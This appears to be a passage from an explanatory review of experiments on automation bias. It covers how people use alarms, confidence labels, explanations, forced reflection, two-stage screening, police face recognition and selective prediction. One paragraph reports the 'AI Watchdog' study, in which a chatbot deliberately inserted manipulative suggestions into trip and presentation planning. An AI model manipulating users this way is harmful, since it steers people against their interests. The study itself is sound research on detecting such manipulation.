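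| Detector | What participants saw | Complied | Relied on silence | Detection accuracy | Tracking score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Overall accuracy | 32% | 47% | 84% | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Weaker | PPV and NPV | 18% | 84% | 86% | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Weaker | Hit rate and specificity | 33% | 38% | 85% | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Stronger | Overall accuracy | 58% | 80% | 90% | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Stronger | PPV and NPV | 48% | 91% | 91% | 7.9 | 12.2 |
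| Stronger | Hit rate and specificity | 55% | 60% | 90% | 7.1 | 11.4 |

People who saw the hit rate and specificity scored about a point less per trial than people who saw the PPV and NPV. Those who saw the overall accuracy did almost as well as the PPV and NPV group. The figures made no significant difference to trust, to compliance or to how well people detected threats. The better scores came from the tracking task. People who knew that the system was right 92% or 97% of the time when it gave no alert mostly left the photographs alone and got on with tracking.

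Du and colleagues think the hit rate and specificity were less useful because people have to combine them with the base rate to find out what an alert or a silence means. The inverse fallacy would also explain the result. A specificity of 69% can sound as if silence is right 69% of the time, but this detector's silence was right 92% of the time. Someone who made that mistake would keep checking the photographs, and these participants did check them, or reported a threat anyway, in 62% of silent trials.

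But the paper's standard for good behaviour is mistaken. It treats relying on silence 84% of the time as close to ideal because silence was right 92% of the time. That is probability matching again, and people would do better to check all the silent trials or none, depending on whether the expected gain from a check outweighs what they lose by making it. With the weaker detector, the expected gain from checking a silent trial was at most 0.4 points, from a 2-in-26 chance of finding a threat worth up to five points. Du and colleagues make the same mistake about an airport alarm with a PPV of 16%, when they suggest that an officer need only search 16 bags for every 100 alarms. The officer can't know which 16 without searching the others. The scores are better evidence that telling people the PPV and NPV helped, because the scores don't depend on this standard.

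Earlier experiments that Du and colleagues review also suggest that predictive values help more than hit rates, though less clearly. In one by Wang and others, an aid labelled some soldiers "unknown", and people who knew how often that label meant an enemy made better use of it. Bagheri and Jamieson saw no sign of a benefit from telling people an aid's hit rate, but they were comparing their results with those of a previous study. In a sonar experiment by Fletcher and others, however, displaying the probability that a target was present didn't make people better at telling targets from noise.

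### A figure from somewhere else

The main risk in displaying a PPV is that it may come from a place where real cases were much more common. To convert it, turn the PPV into odds and multiply by the change in the base-rate odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The stronger detector's alerts were real at odds of 14 to 4 when 30% of trials contained a threat. If only 1% did, the odds would be

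(14/4) × (1/99) / (30/70) = 0.082

which is a PPV of 7.6%. A label promising that 78% of alerts are real would then be wildly wrong, although nothing about the detector had changed. Its overall accuracy would drop only from 90% to 89%. So the simple accuracy figure that worked well in the drone experiment would give almost no hint of the problem, and an operator who took it as the chance that an alert was real would be far more misled than one in the experiment.

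It is safer to calculate the PPV from recent alerts at the place where people will use the system. When events are rare, collecting enough alerts takes time. Among 13 alerts from the example system, you would expect two real ones but could easily see none or four. The NPV is harder to estimate because, although people usually follow up flagged cases anyway, somebody has to examine a sample of unflagged ones to find out how many real cases the system misses.

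Even an accurate PPV cannot help people decide which alerts to accept, because it is the same for every alert. It can only help them decide whether to accept more or fewer. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it can reduce the reliance loss but does not directly reduce the discrimination loss, which was the larger of the two in the experiment they reanalysed.

### Alarms that grade their warnings

Many systems calculate a score for each case but show only whether it crossed a threshold. A *likelihood alarm* shows more of the score by giving different signals for strong and weak alerts. In Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, 60 people worked in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Some had an ordinary alarm that was either red or green, and others had one with an amber light for containers that were "possibly" faulty.

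Both alarms sent 68 alerts for every 100 containers, and 29 of those alerts were for faulty containers. The ordinary alarm showed all 68 as red. The graded one showed 16 as red, of which 14 were for faulty containers, and 52 as amber, of which 15 were. If people couldn't check the containers, the best they could do with the ordinary alarm was to ignore every alert and make 29 mistakes. With the graded alarm, they could repair the containers with red alerts, ignore the amber ones and make only 17 mistakes.

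When people couldn't check the alerts, those with the graded alarm responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of amber ones. They made fewer wrong decisions than people with the ordinary alarm, who responded to about 70% of alerts. When people could check, those with the ordinary alarm checked 92% of alerts, while those with the graded alarm checked 92% of amber alerts but only 37% of red ones. The graded-alarm group completed more of their other work but were no more accurate, because checking revealed the answer with either alarm.

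A graded alarm is less attractive if you are worried about misses. People would have missed about ten faulty containers by ignoring 69% of amber alerts, and about nine by ignoring 30% of ordinary alarms, assuming they couldn't tell which alerts within a grade were real. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found much the same when they measured misses directly in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Their 44 participants, who couldn't check the containers, had either an ordinary alarm, one that added yellow warnings, or one that also added an amber grade between yellow and red. Both graded alarms reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced misses.

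With the extra grade, people answered all 16 red alerts, 12 of 18 amber ones and 1 of 34 yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that people merged the four signals into two, treating yellow like green. If so, an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. Ignoring yellow alerts could also be dangerous, because 18% of them were real. If a miss were 20 times as bad as a needless repair, any alert with more than a 4.8% chance of being real would be worth answering. People should then have answered every alert, whatever its colour, but the colours gave them a reason to ignore the yellow ones.

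*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) tested whether graded labels help as a system becomes more reliable. Participants searched X-rays of baggage with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. With only "danger" and "safe" labels, people became steadily better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones as reliability rose. With four grades, they improved between 70% and 80% but got worse at 90%. The researchers think the vague intermediate labels gave people needless extra decisions when the aid was highly reliable.

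That is plausible, but the study analysed data from only 18 people, with a different six at each level of reliability. A couple of weak searchers in the 90% group could have affected the results, although everyone used both kinds of label. Targets were also in 30% of the bags. When threats are very rare, even a 90% accurate system will produce mostly false alerts, so the strongest alerts may still be worth marking.

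### Systems that state their confidence

A system can also show a probability for each case. These probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often flags are real, so that about 70% of the flags marked 70% are real. Like the PPV, they can become wrong when the base rate changes. In the example system, a case exactly at the threshold is about 63% likely to be real if half of all cases are real, but only 1.7% likely if 1% are.

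Calibrated numbers are useful only if they differ between cases in ways that affect what people should do. If the example system marked every flag "15%", it would be perfectly calibrated, but people would learn no more than they would from the PPV.

Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label on each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they had learned meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right.

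The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. But when the aid was labelled only somewhat confident, people took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. They did not become significantly better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Showing how the aid had reached its recommendation did improve accuracy, mainly because people accepted more of its correct advice.

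Perhaps the labels failed because they rarely changed the best decision. With two options, a recommendation that is 60% likely to be right is still better than the alternative, unless you have evidence of your own against it. The amber and red lights in the chemical plant were different, because 29% and 88% fall on either side of the point where a repair becomes worthwhile. This would also explain why confidence information reduced automation bias in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment with pilots. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid in that study was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots who rejected all such advice were usually right.

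But the students in the vehicle experiment did have evidence of their own. They could see each vehicle's fuel use, speed and visibility, and the weather on its route. They should have trusted their own calculation when it disagreed with an aid labelled 60%, and been more careful before overruling one labelled 90%. People also had their own evidence in experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, where they judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Graded ratings didn't help them use the aid better, whether the ratings were likelihood ratios, percentages or another kind of number.

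Results with real AI systems are also mixed. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw the AI's probability for each patient, which is more informative than any PPV, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

Some experiments suggest that language models affect people's judgement when they express uncertainty in words. In a preregistered experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

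Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could judge whether answers from real language models were correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence made people's judgements more realistic and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. This approach depends on the model's internal confidence being a good guide to accuracy. If that confidence is high for a wrong answer, reporting it will make people more likely to believe the answer.

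### What the results suggest about the causes

The evidence only partly supports the theory of base-rate neglect. Some people can use a base rate when it is presented as natural frequencies, so they weren't simply convinced that it was irrelevant. But the theory also predicts that learning the PPV should make people more cautious about alerts. In the drone experiment, people who saw a PPV of 54% complied with alerts less often than those who saw a hit rate of 87%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The big change was in how they responded when the system gave no alert. The experiment wasn't a hard test of the theory, because threats were common and participants could learn from feedback after every trial.

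People in the chemical plant behaved much as the sensible-response view predicts. They answered nearly all the alerts that were very likely to be real, ignored most of those that weren't, and saved their checks for the uncertain ones. Neither careless trust in machines nor a general dislike of them would produce that pattern. But they had little to weigh against the alarm, because they had either only the coloured light to go on or a check that showed them whether the alert was real.

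The radiologists and the students choosing vehicles had to combine the machine's odds with imperfect evidence of their own, and the odds didn't make either group more accurate overall. This favours the view that people misweigh evidence, at least in work that requires judgement. If a hospital adds a probability to each flag, its radiologists may not know how much of that probability comes from a shadow they have already noticed.

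## Does making people check improve their judgement?

If people accept false alerts because they don't check the evidence, knowing how often alerts are false won't help them. Researchers have therefore tried to get people to check, for example by showing them the machine's reasons, making them decide before they see its advice and letting them see it make mistakes.

A remedy can make people accept fewer false alerts just by making them suspicious of every alert. In the example system, 90 of the 585 alerts are true. If a warning makes an operator who used to act on every alert reject a fifth of them at random, she avoids 99 needless actions but misses 18 real cases. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless action, those misses are as bad as 360 needless actions, so the warning does much more harm than good.

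Suppose instead that she learns to check the alerts, and recognises 80% of the false ones but wrongly dismisses 10% of the true ones. She avoids 396 needless actions, and her 9 misses are as bad as 180 needless actions. Both remedies lead her to accept fewer false alerts, so both can look successful in an experiment that measures only how often people follow wrong advice.

### Explanations

An explanation can expose a mistake if it contains something the user can check. If a program identifies a maze's exit and draws the route, the user can easily see whether the line goes through a wall. A heat map on an X-ray is less useful. It shows which part of the image most influenced the diagnosis, but a map centred on a harmless shadow can look just like one centred on a tumour.

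An explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer. It draws their attention to the evidence for that answer, and they may think the system is competent just because it gives an explanation.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested AI explanations on 1,626 people recruited online. Some answered the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, and others judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. The researchers chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that people could do best by combining its judgement with their own. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in a review or a short argument for the answer to a law-school question.

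On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlighting was added. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and mislead them when it was wrong.

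No program could write good arguments for the law-school questions at the time, so one of the researchers wrote them, including one for each wrong option in the same tone as the rest. This made them a hard test. Language models can now write a competent case for a wrong answer without help.

Bansal's team also tried highlighting the evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, which were roughly the right ones to doubt, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

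In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps used to explain this advice highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have revealed the mistakes. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased advice lowered that by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians may have missed the mistakes because they didn't know what the heat map for a good diagnosis should look like.

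Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments on over-reliance and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In a study of 1,403 people selecting job candidates, complex explanations increased mental effort and made the information harder to use. In another study, of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. The review shows how explanations can fail but is less useful for estimating how often they do, because it didn't calculate an average effect and excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

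In a more encouraging study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. Explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, chiefly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow.

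Ease of checking may also matter in fact-checking. Earlier experiments found that general summaries written by an AI could persuade people of wrong conclusions. *Show me the evidence* (2026) instead tested explanations of how relevant parts of the evidence contributed to the AI's verdict. People didn't follow wrong advice more often with these explanations than with none, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them catch mistakes. The researchers also warn that selective or out-of-context evidence could be highly persuasive.

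Doctors who already have a good AI prediction may gain little from an explanation of it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The increase from adding the explanation wasn't statistically significant, and practice could account for it because the explanation always came last.

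Explanations can also improve results without making people better judges of the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers caution that these results don't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. If explanations mainly make people more willing to accept advice, they could be a poor remedy where five in six alerts are false, because most of the extra alerts people accept would be false.

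The same explanation may affect people differently. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, written explanations misled people with no experience of AI 73.3% of the time and people with some experience 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled people with some experience 59.0% of the time. The groups probably differed in other ways too, so experience with AI may not explain the difference between them.

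### Making people think first

If people don't bother to evaluate explanations, a designer can make them stop and think before they accept the advice. Psychologists call such interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples.

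*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of this idea with AI. The researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. In the ordinary versions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forced versions, they first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button to ask for the suggestion.

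The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the other two.

| Version | All questions | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time if they were forced to reflect. Reflection more than tripled their accuracy on these questions, though people without AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, so a loss of about 5 points on those cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the rest. Everyone would have done better by always copying the AI.

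Forced reflection reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than their acceptance of right advice, so it did more than make them suspicious of everything. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that five in six alerts are false and that forced reflection changes people's accuracy by the amounts observed. In every 100 alerts, it would prevent about 16 needless actions and cause 0.8 misses. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless action, the benefit and the harm are about equal.

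Buçinca and colleagues report that forced reflection mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning people who enjoy mental effort, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share of people who found the right ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The groups differed more in the share who also chose the best replacement, which rose from 2% to 11% in the high group but only from 3% to 6% in the low group. The low group's rise could be due to chance.

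People rated the forced versions as more complex than the ordinary ones. Those with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked the forced versions less, although they benefited at least as much as anyone else. A company that chose a design based on users' preferences could easily reject the more helpful one.

The three methods of forcing reflection did not differ significantly. Other researchers have since examined the first method, in which people decide before seeing the advice. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Agudo and others in which people judged whether defendants were guilty. Participants were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own opinion.

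However, in a study by Cabitza and others of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, the doctors were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's advice before deciding, although wrong advice also influenced them more. Some doctors who decided first kept their original answer when the AI disagreed. Deciding first therefore seems to protect people from wrong advice partly by making them less willing to accept any advice, including when it is right.

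Requiring more effort can also make a warning less effective. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot whose replies included manipulative suggestions. Without a warning, they went along with 71.7% of these suggestions. A warning shown at the time reduced that to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, it had no detectable benefit compared with no warning.

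The researchers suggest that writing a response used up attention people needed for the chatbot's message, but they didn't test this. With only 30 people in each version, they could also have missed a modest benefit. They measured compliance only with manipulative suggestions, so they can't rule out that the plain warning made people reject good suggestions too.

### Seeing the machine fail

Experiencing a system's mistakes may affect people more than being told about them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All learned that the aid could be wrong, but only half encountered wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers knew which readings people had to look up to verify each diagnosis, so they could measure checking directly.

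People who had experienced failures checked more, but they still didn't look up everything they needed. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis in the main part of the experiment, a few participants followed it, and they had generally checked less than the others. This supports the idea that more checking helps people catch errors. It is much weaker evidence that experiencing failures helps, because too few people followed the wrong diagnosis to usefully compare the two kinds of training.

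The order in which people see a system's successes and failures also affects their judgement. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and others with 116 people, in which those who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first. The second group, however, underestimated what the system could do. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may therefore have encouraged the radiologists to rely on the system too much. But starting with ten failures could have led them to reject good suggestions.

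Training would also need to include cases the system missed. Matzen and others found that people had more difficulty noticing when an AI had missed a target than when it had raised a false alarm. Practising only on false alarms teaches people to question the system's alerts, but doesn't prepare them to look for targets it failed to flag.

### Accountability

People might check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students who did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. They held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for something narrower, such as response speed, or for nothing. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced errors of both omission and commission, but accountability for speed did not.

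This distinction matters to employers because speed is easy to measure. A radiologist whose hospital counts the scans she reads per hour is accountable for her speed, which gives her a reason to check less. Accountability for only one kind of mistake could also distort her decisions. If she can be sued for a missed tumour but not for an unnecessary scan, she may follow up every flag, as some radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to do.

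A later experiment by Kupfer and others found less benefit from accountability. In it, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they verified the dashboard's recommendations. Telling them about its possible errors did increase checking, and people who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Perhaps a specific warning helps more than a reminder of responsibility because people learn what to look for.

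Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. But their review covers only studies published since 2015, so it leaves out the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. The two experiments are compatible if expecting to explain a particular decision affects people more than a general reminder does.

How serious a task seems can also affect how often people check. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, let 72 students give up a few points to take a second look at an image. With a system that produced many false alarms, students looked again more often when the researchers described the task as cancer screening than when they described it as sorting tissue. The researchers didn't report whether the extra looks made them more accurate.

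### Training people to use AI

AI-literacy courses teach people what these systems can do and how they go wrong, but a little knowledge may not help. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with AI advice. People who knew least about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most relied on it most appropriately. If a short course takes someone from no knowledge to moderate knowledge, it might make over-reliance worse. But the study compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it can't show what a course would do.

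There is little direct evidence on whether courses help people catch wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* refers to recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models if they receive AI-literacy training. Even if that is right, using good advice well is a different skill from rejecting bad advice. A proper test would randomly assign people to take a course or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group, so it couldn't test this.

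Knowledge of the subject may be more useful than knowledge of AI. Dikmen and Burns studied 40 students assessing loans and found that those given information about lending relied less on wrong AI predictions. Kücking and others studied 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds and found that those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong advice. Other differences between the groups could explain the wound result, but both findings make sense, because people who know how lenders assess an applicant, for example, can use that knowledge to judge the AI's answer. If they know only that AI makes mistakes, they have to guess which answers are wrong.

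### When checking can't help

Checking helps only if people have evidence whose errors differ from the machine's. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, most people working alone were right about the book reviews that the AI got wrong. On those reviews, explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate, possibly because they had seen it make obvious mistakes and relied on it less. When the same cases are difficult for both people and the machine, a person checking the machine's answer will often repeat its mistake, as happened in the Detroit line-up.

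People also have to be willing to act on what they find. Prompting people to check can help with what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, but not with the strong form, in which people have already seen the contrary evidence. For both forms, the researchers propose "reflection machines", which question people about their decisions, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt the machine's advice. The paper doesn't test whether either would help people reject wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice.

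Finally, checking takes time. In experiments by Cao and others, people who had less time to make a final decision were more influenced by the AI's suggestion. People who had longer to study the problem before seeing the suggestion trusted their own judgement more.

The operator who checks all 585 alerts saves the equivalent of 216 needless actions, or about 0.37 per check. If a needless action wastes an hour, a check is worth making only if it takes less than about 22 minutes. Ten-minute checks are well worth making, but checking every alert would take nearly 98 hours. If she has only 20 hours, she can check about a fifth of the alerts, and fewer if she has to check each one more carefully.

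## Does it help to change which alerts people see?

If an operator gets 585 alerts and has time to check a fifth of them, her employer could send her fewer alerts, with a larger share of them real, instead of trying to improve her judgement. This may help more than explanations or training if poor alarms are the main problem, or if people combine a machine's evidence badly with their own.

### A second test before anyone looks

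One way to do this is to run every flagged case through a second test and pass on only the cases that it flags too. Suppose the second test has the same 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate as the first, and its errors are independent. It keeps 81 of the 90 true alerts and about 25 of the 495 false ones:

PPV = 81 / (81 + 24.75) = 76.6%

The second test is no better than the first, but 15% of the cases it examines are real, compared with 1% for the first.

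*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) works through a similar example for air cargo. A cheap scanner flags 590 of 10,100 items, including 90 of the 100 that contain explosives. Only the flagged items go through a slower, more expensive scanner, which flags 88 of the 90 real threats and 25 of the 500 false alarms. The PPV rises from 15% to 78%, while the overall hit rate falls from 90% to 88%.

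The hit rate falls because a real case now has to set off both tests. With two equally good tests, it falls to 81%, so 19 real cases in 100 go undetected instead of 10. Requiring both tests is still better if a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless action. Counting the misses, acting on the remaining 106 alerts does as much harm as 405 needless actions, compared with 695 for acting on all 585.

All this depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 remain, the PPV is only 25%, and the total cost is 628, not much lower than with no second test. If it repeats more than about 64% of them, missing nine real cases does more harm than removing the other false alarms does good.

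A second program that reads the same X-ray could easily be that bad, because the same shadow may cause both to err. A different type of scan would be a better second test. Likewise, a suspect's phone records would be a better check on a face-recognition match than a second face-recognition program. Even before any radiologist sees the case, a hospital commits correlation neglect if it treats two similar programs as independent.

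The supplier's figures usually describe performance on ordinary harmless cases, but the only harmless cases that reach the second test are those the first machine wrongly flagged, so the figures won't show the problem. The buyer needs to try the second test on past alerts that turned out to be false. Cazares recommends calculating the hit rate, false-alarm rate, PPV and NPV for the two stages together, over every item that enters the first stage.

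A second stage also makes people's habit of complying with alarms less harmful. In the simulated chemical plant, people complied with nearly all alarms at a PPV of 0.7. Doing the same would be reasonable for the 106 alerts left after the second stage, but not for the original 585.

### Retesting mined patterns

The same method works for correlations. The program that tested 10,000 candidate associations reported 80 real ones and 495 false ones. If a researcher retests all 575 on fresh data, again with 80% power at the 5% level, 64 real associations and about 25 false ones pass. The PPV rises from 14% to 72%.

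Earlier, tightening the significance level to 0.1% gave a similar PPV, 76%, but found only 31 of the real associations. Retesting finds twice as many because it uses more data. If the researcher could collect the same amount of new data for each of the 10,000 candidates, pooling the old and new data and testing once would find about 83 of the real associations, with a threshold that lets through the same 25 false findings. But retesting needs new data on only 575 candidates.

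The new data also must not have the same faults as the old data. New records processed in the same way as Kaur and colleagues' income data would show the same false spike at age 38, so the spike would pass a retest. If faults like this caused half of the 495 false findings, only about a fifth of the findings that passed the retest would be real.

### Strict thresholds on London's streets

A stricter threshold takes fewer resources than a second test. London's Metropolitan Police use a stricter threshold for live face recognition, in which cameras on busy streets compare passers-by with a watchlist. The list includes suspects, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under court-imposed conditions.

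The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment. The watchlist held roughly 17,000 people in January, and the minimum match score was 0.64. The January entries add up to about 307,000 faces and 200 alerts, two of which the force recorded as false. From January to August, the force recorded 13 of about 2,370 alerts as false, so the PPV was above 99%.

That is remarkable for such a low base rate. In January, the cameras found about one person on the watchlist for every 1,550 faces scanned. A system with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced more than 15,000 false alerts from the same crowds.

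The South East Londoner reports that 87.5% of the force's alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure may be based on very few alerts (seven false alerts out of eight is 87.5%), and the software may have improved as well as the settings.

The record has no column for people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert, so the published figures can't be used to calculate the hit rate. In January it was about 79% if 250 people on the watchlist passed the cameras, but about 10% if 2,000 did. Testers can estimate the hit rate by adding photographs of volunteers to a list and having them walk past the cameras, but volunteers may be easier to recognise than wanted people in a crowd.

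Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial of live facial recognition at London stations and got one alert, which was false. Perhaps hardly anyone on their watchlist passed the cameras, or perhaps the system missed the people who did. We can't tell which from the number of alerts.

A "true" alert also means only that the software recognised somebody on the list. Of the 200 alerts in January, 112 led to an arrest, 23 to some other outcome and 65 to no action. Some of those 65 may have been offenders found to be obeying their court conditions. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* objects that most people flagged in an earlier period weren't wanted for arrest. If the purpose is to find people to arrest, the PPV is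 much lower than 99%.

Officers seem to examine the alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from over three million faces in the year to September 2025. Officers didn't stop four of the people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert.

But a very high PPV may make it harder for someone who is wrongly flagged to persuade an officer of the mistake, because the officer has good reason to believe an alert when more than 99% of them are right. The South East Londoner reports that officers held a man for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest even though he had shown them several identity documents.

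A low overall error rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in the false alerts were black, and that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were black and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about one time in 18. If a fifth were black, it would happen about one time in 13,000.

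It may be acceptable for cameras to miss a wanted person in the street, since the police are no worse off than they would be without cameras, as long as officers keep looking for suspects as hard as before. But in medicine, there is evidence that people respond differently when a machine flags nothing than when they have no machine.

### When the system withholds its advice

*Selective prediction* means hiding a system's advice when it is likely to be wrong and asking the person to decide alone. Developers usually evaluate it by simulation, assuming people will do as well on those cases as they would without any AI.

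Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three, and decided whether to treat each condition.

Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, they replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Because no real system would identify its errors perfectly, they also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of all those hidden.

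The table covers only conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as one to hide. A false positive here means treating a condition the patient didn't have, and a false negative means failing to treat one the patient did have.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
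| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra needless treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. This was still better than showing the wrong advice. But Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat respiratory failure may do more harm than treating patients who don't have it, so a hospital shouldn't assume that hiding doubtful advice is safe.

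They suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found no disease. Doctors who are used to ordinary alarms could easily make this mistake, because an alarm's silence is reassuring. But if a system withholds its prediction equally often for patients with and without pneumonia, the message gives no information about whether a patient has it, and a doctor who thought pneumonia was 50% likely should stay at 50%.

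The predictions that remained on the screen may have contributed. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and withholds its prediction for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and may seem to explain the patient's symptoms.

The researchers had tried to prevent this misunderstanding. Before continuing, clinicians had to tick a statement that the AI might or might not believe the patient had a deferred condition. Ticking a required box is weak evidence that they understood the statement. More practice with such tools might help. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used them and by only 2 among those who had. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers didn't statistically test the difference between the two increases.

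Tiredness is another possible cause, because the cases without AI always came first and false negatives rose about equally in both groups. An extra group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown how much performance changed over the session.

### Giving people only the uncertain cases

Selective prediction hides the machine's weakest advice but leaves every decision to a person. A more radical approach lets the machine decide cases where its confidence is high. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out when this is worthwhile and tested it on fact-checking. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists.

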